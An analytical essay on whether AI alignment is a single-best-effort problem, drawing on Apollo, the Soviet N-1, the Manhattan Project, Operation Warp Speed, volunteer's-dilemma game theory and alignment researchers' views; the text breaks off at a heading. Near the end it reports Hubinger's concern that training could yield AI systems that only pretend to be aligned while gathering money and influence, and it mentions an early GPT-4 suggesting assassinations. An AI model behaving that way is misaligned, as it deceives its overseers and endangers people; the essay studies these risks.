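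NASA accepted a fixed goal and a fixed date before it had decided how to meet them. It then worked backwards from the date to set deadlines for thousands of systems. When two methods would both work, it generally chose the better-proven, more expensive one. Apollo spent money to reduce risk, mostly by making existing technologies more powerful, smaller or more reliable. Haigh points out that nobody can plan such a schedule around fundamental scientific breakthroughs, because their timing is unpredictable.

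Haigh contrasts Apollo with ARPANET, the government computer network that became the basis of the internet. ARPANET had received less than a thousandth of Apollo's funding by the time Apollo ended. It started small and changed as people used it, and email became its most popular application even though its builders had justified the network by a different use. If Haigh is right, Apollo is a good model only for problems where the goal is clear and engineers already understand the science in outline.

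The fixed deadline also contributed to the deaths of the three Apollo 1 astronauts, who died in a fire during a ground test in January 1967. A review found failures in both management and design, and the flight controller Gene Kranz told his team that they had been too keen on the schedule to stop and deal with the problems they saw every day. NASA was able to halt crewed flights for 20 months and still land on time. Managers under more pressure from a rival might not have felt able to wait.

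### The Soviet lunar programme

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 and the first person into space in 1961. Its plan to land a cosmonaut on the Moon relied on a giant rocket called the N-1. All four N-1 launches, between February 1969 and November 1972, failed before the first stage finished burning. The second destroyed a launch pad on 3 July 1969, less than three weeks before Apollo 11 landed. The government suspended the project in 1974 and did not let the press describe it until 1989.

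Siddiqi (2014), in *Fighting Each Other*, traces much of the trouble to a dispute about propellants. Soviet rockets came from design bureaus, state organisations that competed for government contracts, each led by a powerful chief designer. Sergei Korolev's bureau was responsible for the N-1, and Valentin Glushko's was the country's leading maker of large rocket engines. Korolev wanted engines that burned kerosene with liquid oxygen, which is efficient but requires keeping the oxygen extremely cold. Glushko wanted propellants that were toxic but could be stored in a rocket for long periods, partly because the armed forces needed missiles that were always ready to launch and would buy the same engines.

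In July 1962, a government commission under Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, reviewed the N-1 for two weeks and voted unanimously for Korolev's choice. Glushko refused to build the engines. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, tried to reconcile the two men by inviting them and their wives to his country house, but failed. The contract went to Nikolai Kuznetsov, an aircraft engine designer whose bureau had never flown a rocket engine.

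Glushko kept trying to replace the N-1. He offered his engines to another missile designer, Mikhail Yangel, for a competing rocket. Later he joined Vladimir Chelomei, who ran a large group of missile firms, in proposing a Moon rocket called the UR-700. When the government approved it in 1967, more than 500 organisations were already working on the N-1. The government abandoned the UR-700 the following year. A separate project aimed to send cosmonauts around the Moon without landing, although this could have been a step in the landing programme, as Apollo 8 was for NASA.

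Siddiqi argues that the Soviet authorities paid competing bureaus more to reduce the risk of failure than to encourage innovation. Officials were supposed to compare proposals and fund the best. But they often knew too little about spaceflight to judge between them, and they feared offending the designers' political patrons, so they sometimes approved several projects for the same purpose.

The Soviet Union had one funder and held a formal competition, but Khrushchev, unlike the manager in Deb and colleagues' model, could not get the loser to help the winner.

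### Did division cause the N-1's failure?

Siddiqi concludes that the decisions of 1962 doomed the N-1. The split deprived the rocket of Glushko, the country's most experienced engine designer. It also left Kuznetsov short of places to test his engines, because Glushko's missile engines occupied most of the main test site.

Other causes are also plausible. *Why the Soviets Lost the Moon Race*, Siddiqi's article for general readers in Smithsonian magazine, says there is no single explanation, but gives the most weight to a late start, chaotic management and a lack of money.

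The Soviet leadership did not commit to a landing until August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech. This late start probably explains why the Soviet Union lost the race. It does not explain why all four rockets failed, though it may have contributed by making the engineers hurry.

Money was short because the Soviet Union was trying to match the American nuclear arsenal. The organisations that built the N-1 Moon rocket also built missiles. The armed forces largely controlled the space budget and saw little use for a Moon rocket. Two successive defence ministers openly opposed lunar flights, and a unified programme would have faced the same opposition.

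The most direct technical cause was probably the lack of ground testing. The N-1's first stage had 30 engines that had to work together, and the designers had to plan for one or two failing. The programme didn't build a stand for testing the whole stage because it would have taken money and time. Leonid Voskresensky, one of Korolev's long-standing deputies, resigned in 1964 after a bitter argument about this decision.

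These explanations overlap, because rivalry made it harder to test the engines and rival projects used up resources that the N-1 needed. But it is unclear how much more money the N-1 would have received if those projects had closed, since missiles had priority for most of it. Division probably made failure more likely, but the evidence doesn't show that a united programme would have landed anyone on the moon, and any landing would very likely still have come after Apollo's.

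Both sides' engines flew on other rockets. Glushko's went into the Proton, which was still in regular use when Siddiqi wrote. The American company Aerojet bought about three dozen of Kuznetsov's in the 1990s, and Orbital Sciences flew some of them on its Antares rocket from 2013. Investigators traced the loss of one Antares in 2014 to a pump in one of these engines. The Soviet Union thus had two workable approaches but did not get either to the Moon in time.

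Dividing the money turned out differently in Soviet missile development. In the late 1960s, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev could not decide between two designers' proposals for a new intercontinental missile, so he funded both. Siddiqi describes this as a waste of billions of rubles, but the country got its missiles. The military budget was probably large enough to put both projects above their effort thresholds, whereas the Moon budget was too small to do the same for its projects.

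The Soviet atomic bomb project is weak evidence for concentrating effort in a single project. It had almost unlimited resources and little internal competition, and it succeeded in 1949, but the Americans had already shown that a bomb was possible, and spies had supplied details of a working design.

### The Manhattan Project's parallel methods

The Manhattan Project ran from 1942 to 1946 and cost about $2.2 billion, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars. It had one funder, one goal and one manager, General Leslie Groves of the US Army. It kept many more technical options open, at great expense, though people often cite it alongside Apollo as a model of concentrated effort.

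An atomic bomb needs either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1% of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest because it is chemically almost identical. Plutonium has to come from a nuclear reactor. In the spring of 1942, the scientists in charge had five candidate methods. Three would separate uranium-235 by spinning uranium in centrifuges, pushing it as a gas through porous barriers (gaseous diffusion), or bending a beam of it with magnets. The other two would make plutonium in different kinds of reactor.

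That May, James Conant, a chemist who helped direct the work, warned that the five methods looked about equally promising but would probably not take equally long, so dropping some might mean unknowingly keeping a slow one. The government continued with all five at first, then dropped the centrifuge as a production method that November. In 1944 Groves added a separation plant that used differences in temperature, a method the Navy had been developing.

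By 1945, the Manhattan Project was running its remaining separation methods in sequence instead of as competing options. The thermal diffusion plant enriched the uranium slightly, the gaseous diffusion plant enriched it further, and the electromagnetic plant brought it to the level a bomb needed. Part of the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb came through this chain. The maximum rule doesn't describe this outcome well, because the methods together produced more than the best of them could have produced alone.

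The project also worked on two bomb designs. The gun design fired one piece of nuclear material into another. The implosion design used explosives to squeeze a ball of material from all sides, which was much harder to get right. The laboratory at Los Alamos at first expected to use guns for both uranium and plutonium, and kept a small group working on implosion. In 1944, measurements showed that plutonium from reactors released too many stray neutrons for a gun, so the bomb would blow itself apart before most of the material could react. The laboratory then reorganised around implosion and tested a plutonium implosion bomb in July 1945.

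What would have happened if the project had funded only its early favourites depends on the choice:

- **Only the centrifuge for uranium.** Some of the project's leaders thought this the most promising separation method in early 1942. Engineers did not make it work on a large scale until long after the war, so the Hiroshima bomb would almost certainly not have been ready in 1945.
- **Only the gun design.** The United States would still have had a uranium bomb in 1945, but it could not have used its plutonium until someone developed implosion from the beginning.
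- **Only plutonium, with both bomb designs.** This would probably have been enough for the test in July 1945. With hindsight, then, the first nuclear explosion did not depend on the huge effort to enrich uranium.

Nobody could have known in 1942 that the last of these would be enough. The Congressional Research Service explains that the project produced both materials because it was uncertain how well each production method would work.

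This insurance depended on a very large budget. The project was first estimated to cost about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, and it ended up costing roughly fifteen times as much. In February 1944, congressional leaders in effect gave the War Department unlimited funding, though they knew almost nothing about the project. A programme limited to the first estimate would have had to choose one or two paths early. The Manhattan Project therefore fits the splitting model's second case, in which the funder can afford to take several approaches past their thresholds.

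### Operation Warp Speed's vaccine portfolio

The US government launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020, with the aim of having hundreds of millions of vaccine doses by early 2021. It committed more than $10 billion to six candidates by the end of 2020. They used three technologies, with two candidates for each:

| Technology | Candidates | First US authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Messenger RNA | Pfizer–BioNTech | December 2020 |
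| | Moderna | December 2020 |
| Harmless virus as carrier | Johnson & Johnson | February 2021 |
| | AstraZeneca–Oxford | None |
| Protein | Novavax | July 2022 |
| | Sanofi–GSK | None |

Choosing different technologies made the projects less likely to fail together. No messenger RNA vaccine had reached general use before, and an unexpected problem with the technology might have stopped both Pfizer and Moderna. But all six vaccines trained the immune system to recognise the same part of the virus, the spike protein. If that had been the wrong target, all six might have failed.

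The government also paid companies to begin manufacturing before the trials had finished. Some doses might have proved useless, but the government judged that a delay would be worse. Unlike Nelson's air force, it carried several candidates through most of the expensive stage.

The effect of a single bet is harder to judge, partly because there were at least two early favourites. AstraZeneca's vaccine, developed at the University of Oxford, looked like the leader in the spring of 2020 and received an American commitment of up to $1.2 billion that May. Its US trial then stopped for more than six weeks after a participant fell ill, and did not report its main results until March 2021. A government that had relied on AstraZeneca alone would have waited months longer. Moderna, another early favourite, was the first company to begin a human trial in the United States. With Moderna alone, Americans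 would still have had a vaccine in December 2020, but far fewer doses in the first months.

Pfizer would probably have gone ahead in either case. It paid for its own development work and took a large advance order from Warp Speed, while its partner BioNTech had support from the German government. Some of the insurance came from outside the American programme, so crediting only Warp Speed would overstate what it achieved.

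Vaccines also differ from a Moon landing because a second success is useful. Several successful projects meant more factories and some protection against production problems at any one project. Discovery is close to a single best effort problem, since one working formula is enough to show that vaccination is possible. But protecting a population depends on the total number of doses and how many people take them, so it is closer to an aggregate effort problem.

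### What a few famous cases can prove

People remember Apollo and the Manhattan Project because they worked. A funder deciding whether to concentrate effort needs to know how often concentrated projects succeed. Famous successes can't provide that rate because they leave out the failures. At most, they show what share of successful projects were concentrated. Suppose that 20 governments concentrate their effort and 20 divide it, and that 5 in each group succeed. If historians write mainly about the successful projects that had one name and one leader, readers will see the five concentrated projects that succeeded and miss the 15 that failed.

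The American response to the oil crises of the 1970s is a less famous comparison. The government spent more on energy research over 35 years than on Apollo, but the Congressional Research Service reports that people generally regard the programmes of the 1970s as less successful. As part of the response, the government also set up the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980 to back large projects that industry found too risky, but it closed in 1986.

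| Programme | Total cost, 2008 dollars | Fiscal years | Average per year | Peak share of federal spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | $22 billion | 5 | $4 billion | 1.0% |
| Apollo | $98 billion | 14 | $7 billion | 2.2% |
| Energy technology research | $118 billion | 35 | $3 billion | 0.5% |

Lower annual spending may be part of the reason, though energy research averaged $7 billion a year between 1975 and 1980, about the same as Apollo. The goals were also less clear. Policymakers wanted a variety of energy sources, commercial success and less environmental damage, and these sometimes conflicted. The programme had no single event, like a landing or an explosion, after which everyone could agree that it had succeeded.

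The Manhattan and Apollo projects also had a different kind of customer from energy technology. Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* reports an argument by American and British researchers that both projects served a single government customer. They could succeed without large numbers of companies and households adopting what they made. An energy technology that nobody buys has failed, even if the best laboratory has made it work.

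A project with one funder can still pursue several approaches, a distinction that people who cite these projects in favour of concentration also tend to miss. Apollo had one funder and soon settled on one plan, but the Manhattan Project and Warp Speed each had one main funder and paid for several approaches well into production. The Soviet lunar programme also had one funder, the state, which owned every bureau. The clearest organisational difference is that Groves and NASA's leaders could end work on an approach and move its people and money elsewhere, while Soviet officials often could not. NASA's own history also calls Apollo a triumph of management, although the agency has an obvious interest in that explanation.

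Even this pattern could easily be a coincidence. Of the four main cases, the three with effective central control succeeded and the one without it, the Soviet programme, failed. If control made no difference and one of the four was bound to fail, the Soviet programme would still have had a one in four chance of being the one that failed. It also had less money and a later start than its rival, so it would have been the most likely to fail anyway.

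## Who pays for the best effort when everyone benefits?

The United States paid for Apollo and the Manhattan Project because its leaders thought the country itself would gain enough to justify the cost. When a project produces a global public good, much of the benefit goes to people who paid nothing. A funder may still have good reason to pay for it, though perhaps not for as much as the world needs.

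### When one actor will pay for everything

A single best effort good can be easy to supply, because an actor who gains more than the whole cost has a reason to provide it alone. Suppose a system for diverting asteroids costs $20 billion, and that without it a rich country has a 1 in 1,000 chance of suffering $50 trillion of damage. The system is then worth $50 billion to that country, so building it yields a net gain of $30 billion even if nobody else contributes.

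Whether any country will build a system alone depends on the largest gain to any one country, not the total. If a system costs $20 billion and 100 small countries would each gain $1 billion from it, their combined gain is five times the cost, but none of them would build it alone.

The economist Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if some of its members gain enough from a public good to provide it whatever the others do. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that states may be such a group for AI safety. A great power might, for example, enforce safety standards that mainly serve its own interests but also benefit everyone else. But they warn that great powers acting separately could encourage racing, which would undo some of the benefit.

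### The volunteer's dilemma

When several actors would each gain more from a good than it costs to provide, the good can become less certain to be provided, because each may wait for another to act. Diekmann (1985) analysed this problem in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. In the simplest version, n identical actors decide at the same time whether to act. If at least one acts, everyone receives a benefit b, and each actor who acts bears a smaller cost c. Each actor therefore does better by acting only if they expect nobody else to act.

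The ideal outcome is for exactly one actor to volunteer. Once the actors have settled on who it is, nobody has a reason to change their choice. But as Diekmann (1993) points out, they usually cannot reach such an outcome without coordination. If nothing distinguishes the actors, the natural prediction is the symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which each holds back with the same probability q and nobody could do better by changing their own behaviour. Acting must then be exactly as attractive as holding back. Acting gives b − c for certain, and holding back gives b unless all n − 1 others hold back too:

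b − c = b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹)

This gives q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). All n actors hold back with probability qⁿ, so:

Chance that nobody acts = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

The table shows the results when the cost is a fifth of the benefit.

| Actors | Chance that each acts | Nobody acts | Exactly one acts | Two or more act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 32% | 64% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% | 33% | 58% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% | 33% | 51% |
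| 100 | 2% | 20% | 32% | 48% |

Adding capable actors makes failure more likely, up to a limit of c/b, or 20% here. Duplication is an even more common problem. At least two actors pay about half the time with ten actors, and more often with fewer. (In this model a second effort is pure waste, because the first is sure to succeed.)

Even a simple agreement would help a lot. If the benefit is 100 and the cost is 20, each actor in the mixed equilibrium can expect 80, the same as it would get by always volunteering. If ten actors drew lots to choose one volunteer, each could expect 98.

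*Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* (2009) concludes that making failure more damaging can make a group more likely to avoid it. If the benefit in the example were ten times larger, the chance that none of the ten actors volunteers would fall from 17% to about 1%. But actors respond to the stakes as they see them, so if all ten thought the benefit was half its true size, the chance would rise from 17% to 36%.

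These figures depend on the actors being identical and unable to see what the others do. Weesie (1994) explains in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* that actors who can see what the others do must also decide how long to wait in the hope that someone else will volunteer. The good may then arrive late rather than never, but a late safety method could be as useless as none if the world needs it by a certain date. The effect of group size is also disputed. Guha (2020) assumes in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* that people dislike not knowing the odds, and finds that provision becomes certain in larger groups because some members always volunteer.

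The mixed equilibrium is also less convincing when actors differ. If there are two, each holds back with a probability equal to the other's ratio of cost to benefit, so the one with more to gain volunteers less often. In practice, others would probably expect the actor with the most at stake to go first. The model is therefore better for explaining how provision can fail than for forecasting how often it will.

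### Best-shot games in the laboratory

Harrison and Hirshleifer tested free riding with a two-player game. The first player decides how much of a public good to buy, and the second sees this before deciding. Both benefit from the larger of the two purchases, but each pays for their own. The table uses the payoffs from a later version of the game, in which each unit costs $0.82. The first unit is worth $1.00 to each player, the second $0.95, and so on.

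| Units bought by one player | Value to each player | Cost to the buyer | Buyer's net gain | Both players' net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | $0.82 | $0.18 | $1.18 |
| 4 | $3.70 | $3.28 | $0.42 | $4.12 |
| 5 | $4.50 | $4.10 | $0.40 | $4.90 |
| 12 | $8.70 | $9.84 | −$1.14 | $7.56 |
| 13 | $9.10 | $10.66 | −$1.56 | $7.54 |

A selfish player who has to pay alone buys four units. If the first player has already bought at least one, a selfish second player buys nothing. The first player can therefore buy nothing and leave the second to buy four, which gives the first player $3.70 and the second $0.42. *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?*, an economics book, reports that Harrison and Hirshleifer's participants played roughly this way. The experimenters did not tell them each other's payoffs, but the players took turns going first, so they could work out that both faced the same choices.

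Prasnikar and Roth (1992), in *Considerations of Fairness and Strategy*, compared a version of the game in which players knew that both had the same payoffs with one in which they knew only their own. Each participant played the same role for ten rounds, with a different partner each round. When players knew both payoffs, no first player contributed anything in the last eight rounds.

With partial information, one player still usually bought four units while the other bought nothing, but *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* reports that the first player paid in more than half of those matches. *Learning in Extensive-Form Games* (Roth and Erev, 1995) reports, however, that payment by the second player had become the most common outcome by the tenth round. The slower learning makes sense because a first player who always pays never discovers that the second would have paid instead. Knowing each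 other's payoffs seems to have had more effect on which player paid than on whether anyone paid.

*What Makes an Allocation Fair?* (Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund, 2002) compared the maximum rule with the sum rule using the same payoff table. Of the 126 participants, 42 played a best-shot game, which uses the maximum rule, for 14 rounds. If both players were selfish, the first should have bought nothing and the second eight units, earning $1.14 and $0.35 respectively. Exactly this happened in 61% of best-shot matches in the last five rounds. Another 42 participants played a version in which both players' purchases were added together, with one player still going first. Only 17% of their matches in the last five rounds had the same result.

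Andreoni and colleagues suggest that people resist an unequal result when an available alternative is both fairer and better for the person who loses out. Under the sum rule, two players can share the cost and both contributions count. Under the maximum rule, only the larger contribution counts, so sharing the cost wastes the smaller one. This may be why many participants accepted one person paying for everything.

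Somebody usually supplied the good in these games despite free riding, but a selfish buyer supplies less than is best for the group. In Prasnikar and Roth's game, the selfish buyer stops at four units, but the players' combined gain is largest at twelve because each unit benefits both of them. The buyer would need at least $1.56 from the other player to buy twelve units instead of four, and the other player would gain $5.00 from the change. If ten players benefited instead of two, nineteen units would be best for the group, but a selfish buyer would still stop at four.

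The experiments were also easier than most real problems. The players moved in a fixed order, saw earlier contributions, and knew exactly what each unit would achieve. AI developers work at the same time, keep some of their research secret, and don't know how much effort alignment requires.

### Would governments pay for alignment?

AI Impacts expected that governments would make a substantial attempt to solve the technical problems if they were not in a race, because it is often worthwhile for one country to provide a single best effort good alone.

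The stakes make this fairly plausible. If a government expected an AI catastrophe to cost its country $50 trillion, research that reduced the probability by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $50 billion to it. But the government would have to believe that the danger was real and that its research could reduce it. Governments might also wait for each other to pay. Even a "substantial attempt" could be much too small, because a government that counts only its own country's losses has no reason to spend as much as would be best for the world.

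The condition about racing is also hard to meet, because a government or company that fears a rival may not want to spend money and time on safety research that the rival will get for free. AI Impacts thought any further technical work done in advance would be highly beneficial.

For now, though, companies rather than governments build the most capable systems, so it matters more what companies gain from alignment.

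### What developers gain from aligned products

Unlike asteroid defence, alignment makes a product better. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) observes that a system is more useful when it does what its developer intends, and that the techniques used to achieve this often make it safer too. A chatbot that ignores instructions is hard to sell, so developers would pay for some alignment research even if they cared nothing about the rest of the world.

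This advantage over most public goods applies mainly to alignment that customers notice. Guest and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI first trained to be as helpful as possible and only afterwards trained to be less harmful. A tester who posed as an opponent of AI reported that the earlier version had suggested assassinating named leaders in the field. Although nobody claims that OpenAI meant to release that version, the example shows that a developer can make a system more useful to its customers without making it safer.

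The market is probably worst at funding research on dangers that products don't yet pose. If a company finds a way to detect deception in systems more capable than people, the benefits may come years later and go largely to other companies' customers, or to people who never use AI. The company's owners and staff have a strong personal reason to prevent a catastrophe, because they would suffer in it too, but their lives and wealth are a tiny part of what everyone would lose.

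Guest and colleagues therefore advise governments and foundations to favour work that reduces large-scale risks a lot relative to how much it increases usefulness. Otherwise their money may replace what companies would have spent. Suppose a company would spend $90 million on a problem and a government gives it $40 million for the same work. If the company then cuts its own spending to $50 million, the best effort is no larger than before.

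### When some alignment is worse than none

Private incentives can also lead a developer to stop alignment work at a dangerous point. More alignment can make a system safe enough for its developer to want to release it, but not safe enough for the release to be good for society. Guest and colleagues call this the "dangerous valley" problem.

Suppose a product would earn its developer $10 billion and bring other people $20 billion in benefits. An accident would cost the world $1 trillion, but the developer would lose only $100 billion of that, perhaps because it would go bankrupt. The developer gains on average from releasing the product if the risk of an accident is below 10%, but society gains only if the risk is below 3%.

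If the risk is 15%, the developer doesn't release the product. If alignment research then reduces the risk to 8%, the developer releases it, and society loses $50 billion on average. More research would eventually bring the risk below 3% and make the release worthwhile for society, but the developer gains less from this extra work than society does.

So companies may have some reason to pay for alignment, but not enough to finish the research. Guest and colleagues suggest licensing, under which a regulator could block the release of a system that poses more risk than society will accept. In the example, a regulator that allowed only risks below 3% would also give the developer a reason to pay for the remaining research.

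### Safety research that also advances capability

Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety measures may involve making AI systems more capable, and others may work only with systems that are already very capable. They call this "safety-capability entanglement". It affects who pays for safety research in two opposite ways.

Entanglement makes companies more willing to pay for safety research, because research that also helps a company build a stronger model is partly an ordinary business investment. A company with advanced models may also be the only one able to run certain experiments.

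On the other hand, it makes companies and governments less willing to share the results. A company may not want to help its competitors, and a government may worry about military uses. Somebody then makes the best effort, but the rest of the world doesn't get the method. Guest and colleagues suggest sharing some of these findings only with groups working to reduce risks, perhaps through national AI safety institutes. This is safer than full publication, but developers outside the group may go without a method they need.

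Entanglement can also make safety spending counterproductive. Guest and colleagues worry that alignment work may speed up capabilities more than safeguards. It could do this by producing ideas that help with both, making existing systems more useful to AI researchers, or attracting more interest in building powerful systems.

### Current staffing and spending

Estimates of the number of people working on AI safety are low and rather uncertain. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* put the total at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in non-technical work such as governance and policy. McAleese's earlier estimate for 2022 was about 400, including 300 in technical work.

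Spending is harder to add up. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder, invited proposals for technical safety research and planned to spend about $40 million on them over five months. That July the UK's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million international fund for alignment research. Each figure covers only one grant programme, and companies generally don't publish what they spend on their own safety teams. A total would also depend on how one counted work that makes a product both safer and more useful.

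Better totals would not show whether enough effort is going into alignment. If alignment is a single best effort problem, the size of the strongest project matters more than the size of the field. Six hundred researchers could mean sixty teams of ten, or one team of 300 and many small ones. Headcounts also leave out computing power, access to advanced models and the quality of the researchers. Above all, nobody knows the effort threshold for alignment, or whether there is one. The field has doubled its technical staff in three years but may still be far below the threshold, or it could already be above it despite looking tiny beside the rest of the AI industry.

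## Is alignment a problem that one project could solve?

Researchers who disagree about how much effort alignment needs often also disagree about what kind of work it is. Some think it needs a new idea, which a handful of people might have. Others think it needs an engineering programme on Apollo's scale, or compare it to air safety, which thousands of organisations must continually maintain.

### A breakthrough by a small group

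The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on alignment since the early 2000s, is best known for the view that the field lacks essential concepts. Nate Soares of MIRI calls the hardest part of the problem a "sharp left turn", in which a system becomes generally capable and its abilities carry over to new situations better than its alignment does. Properties researchers built in may then break. Improving the behaviour of weaker systems would not necessarily help, because the failure appears only after the turn.

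Soares has reviewed various research proposals and thinks the field neglects this problem. He does not think alignment is extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level, and much of his pessimism comes from how few people work on the parts he considers central. If he is right, larger budgets for existing projects would achieve little unless those projects changed what they worked on.

A breakthrough of this kind would fit the maximum rule well, since one group's insight could be enough for everybody. But the possibility of one is a weak reason to put all the effort into one large project. Theorists need time and good colleagues more than expensive equipment, so the effort threshold could be low, which would favour several small groups with different ideas. A large project might also reject an unpopular idea, as NASA nearly did with lunar orbit rendezvous.

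Solving alignment with one project is difficult because nobody can schedule a breakthrough. MIRI once had hopes for mathematical work, including decision theory (the study of how agents should choose), but now seems to put more effort into persuading people to pause AI development first.

### Engineering on Apollo's scale

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has long treated the difficulty of alignment as an open question. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes scenarios in which alignment ranges from very easy to impossible. In the intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it.

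That effort would need expensive equipment. Anthropic argued that some dangers may arise only in systems close to human ability, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers have to see how a model's safety changes as it grows. A group without access to the most capable models could not do this work, however talented its members. This suggests a high effort threshold, but several companies may be above it. Anthropic also favoured a portfolio of approaches within the company, because it could not tell which scenario was true.

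Apollo's engineers also started with an outline understanding of the science, which alignment researchers lack. Martin and Halina's *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* makes a similar point about the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics, and the paper argues that a crash programme would be a much riskier investment in a field whose principles are unknown or changing. The paper is about attempts to build AGI, but its argument seems at least as strong for alignment, where researchers still disagree about what a solution would look like.

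So even people who expect an Apollo-sized effort may not want to concentrate it yet. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how the US government should run a single AGI project if it ever creates one. The report advises giving each line of alignment research its own team, because it is unclear which lines will work, if any. The teams would meet regularly and could merge if one direction looked especially promising. Nelson recommended the same sequence of competition and then concentration for aircraft.

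### Layers of protection

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak expects safety to come from "defence in depth", many imperfect protections that catch one another's failures, and rejects the idea that a single insight will make AI safe. Some of these protections work during training, some work while the system is running, and some, such as monitoring for misuse, depend on people and institutions outside the model.

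Barak compares AI safety with commercial aviation, which now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. The industry took 50 years to cut the death rate per kilometre travelled by a factor of roughly 100. Barak thinks AI is harder in at least two ways. There is much less time, and safety engineers cannot track one simple outcome, as they can in aviation by checking whether a plane landed safely.

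Discovering an alignment method is also only the start of the work, because even a very good method could spread slowly. Cryptographers, for example, knew by 1996 that MD5, an algorithm for checking that nobody has altered a file, had weaknesses. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, and Barak notes that many systems were still using it in 2020.

The value of extra safety layers depends on how much their failures overlap. If three layers each miss one dangerous action in ten, and their failures are independent, only one action in a thousand gets past all three. If they all miss the same actions, one in ten gets through, and the second and third layers add nothing. A single organisation could design all the layers, but its staff might build the same blind spot into each of them.

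On this view, one well-funded project could do much useful research, but it could not solve the problem alone, because every developer has to install the protections and keep them working. Martin and Halina suggest the electrical grid as a better comparison for AI than the bomb. Private companies built the grid piecemeal, people argued about who should control it, and it needed regulation before it could work on a large scale.

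The disagreement with MIRI is partly about whether mistakes are survivable. Airlines became safer by investigating crashes, and AI developers can add layers of protection in the same way if failures are small enough to learn from. But if the first serious failure is a catastrophe, developers would need the right layers in place beforehand, and the comparison with aviation is much weaker.

### Olah's difficulty scale

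Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, put these possibilities on one graph. Its horizontal axis has five levels of difficulty, and its curves show how likely different groups think each level is. The labels are open to interpretation, but roughly they are:

- **Trivial:** ordinary product development is enough.
- **Steam engine:** engineers make steady improvements and learn from accidents, with some help from new science.
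- **Apollo:** success takes an enormous engineering effort.
- **P versus NP:** success depends on a deep theoretical advance. The name comes from an unsolved question in computer science, which asks whether every problem whose answers a computer can check quickly is also one it can solve quickly.
- **Impossible:** nobody can do it, whatever the effort.

The curve for Anthropic's view peaks between steam engine and Apollo, with a second, smaller peak near impossible.

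Readers disagree about whether the scale measures the amount of work or the type of problem. In early 2026, a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk, tried to settle how much work each label represents by estimating it in person-years. All the estimates are rough and were made largely with language models.

| Problem | What the estimate counts | Person-years |
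|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety | Safety work only, about 1700 to 1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry up to Apollo | All work that led to the Moon landings | About 3.5 million |
| P versus NP | Work so far, without a solution | 3,000–6,000 |
| AI safety and alignment | Work so far, since 2001 | 3,600–27,000 |

The contributor then looked at how far the other fields had got after a similar amount of work. Steam engineers reached 3,600 person-years in about 1870, when they had safety valves and much of the theory of heat, and 27,000 near the end of the century, when the job was almost done. Rocket engineers reached the same totals between 1945 and 1954, when their best rockets flew about 200 miles. The contributor judged that alignment was less advanced than steam engine safety at that stage but more advanced than rocketry, and guessed that it was 10% to 20% finished. That would put the whole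 job at 18,000 to 270,000 person-years. Even the top of that range is well below Apollo's total.

This deserves little weight for several reasons. The rocketry figure includes all the engineering, while the steam figure covers only safety, which explains part of the gap between them. Different language models also gave very different totals for AI safety from similar instructions. One estimated 5,300 to 8,700 person-years and another 12,000 to 26,000, and the contributor could not find a clear reason why. As a check, McAleese's headcounts were 400 in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. If the field had always grown at that rate, the total by the end of 2025 would be about 3,800 person-years, close to the bottom of the range. The higher totals depend on counting many more part-time and academic researchers.

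The P versus NP row is more informative than the precise numbers. The contributor guessed that solving it might take between 6,000 and 60,000 person-years, about as much as steam engine safety and far less than Apollo. Yet a government could not get a solution just by hiring more people, because few people can do the work and nobody knows which approach will succeed. Towards the harder end, the scale mostly measures how far a problem depends on new ideas. So a project the size of Apollo may be justified for a problem as hard as Apollo, but may not be for one further along the scale.

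We also can't tell from the total how much of the effort has to be in one place. Inspectors and engineers in many organisations spent thousands of person-years over two centuries making steam engines safe, while the theory of heat came from perhaps a few dozen scientists. Steam engine safety needed both a few discoveries, which anyone could then use, and a great deal of routine work that no single group could have done for everyone. Alignment could easily need both too.

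### Hubinger's case that the hard part is still to come

Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, is more cautious about inferring progress from the work done so far. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he considers most current language models pretty well aligned. If the only remaining task were to train away bad behaviour that people can easily detect, he would rate the difficulty as trivial or at the steam engine level and expect developers to succeed. But he thinks the evidence does little to rule out an Apollo-sized problem. He is somewhat sceptical that alignment is as hard as P versus NP, though he thinks it could come close.

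Hubinger's main reason is that researchers can still check what models do. A person can read a transcript, see that something went wrong and retrain the model. This becomes unreliable once a system does things too complex for people to follow. Hubinger also worries about training systems to pursue long-term goals in the world, such as running a business. Such training could reward gathering money and influence and produce systems that only pretend to be aligned. In early 2024 he gave this a 20% to 25% chance of being a catastrophic problem. It remains his greatest concern, and he says developers have barely encountered it yet.

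Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, makes the same point in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. He describes current work as alignment "on easy mode" because the models are not really superhuman. If he and Hubinger are right, the guess that alignment is 10% to 20% finished could be far too high. The easy problems come first, so solving them gives little indication of how much work the rest will take.

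### No landing to observe

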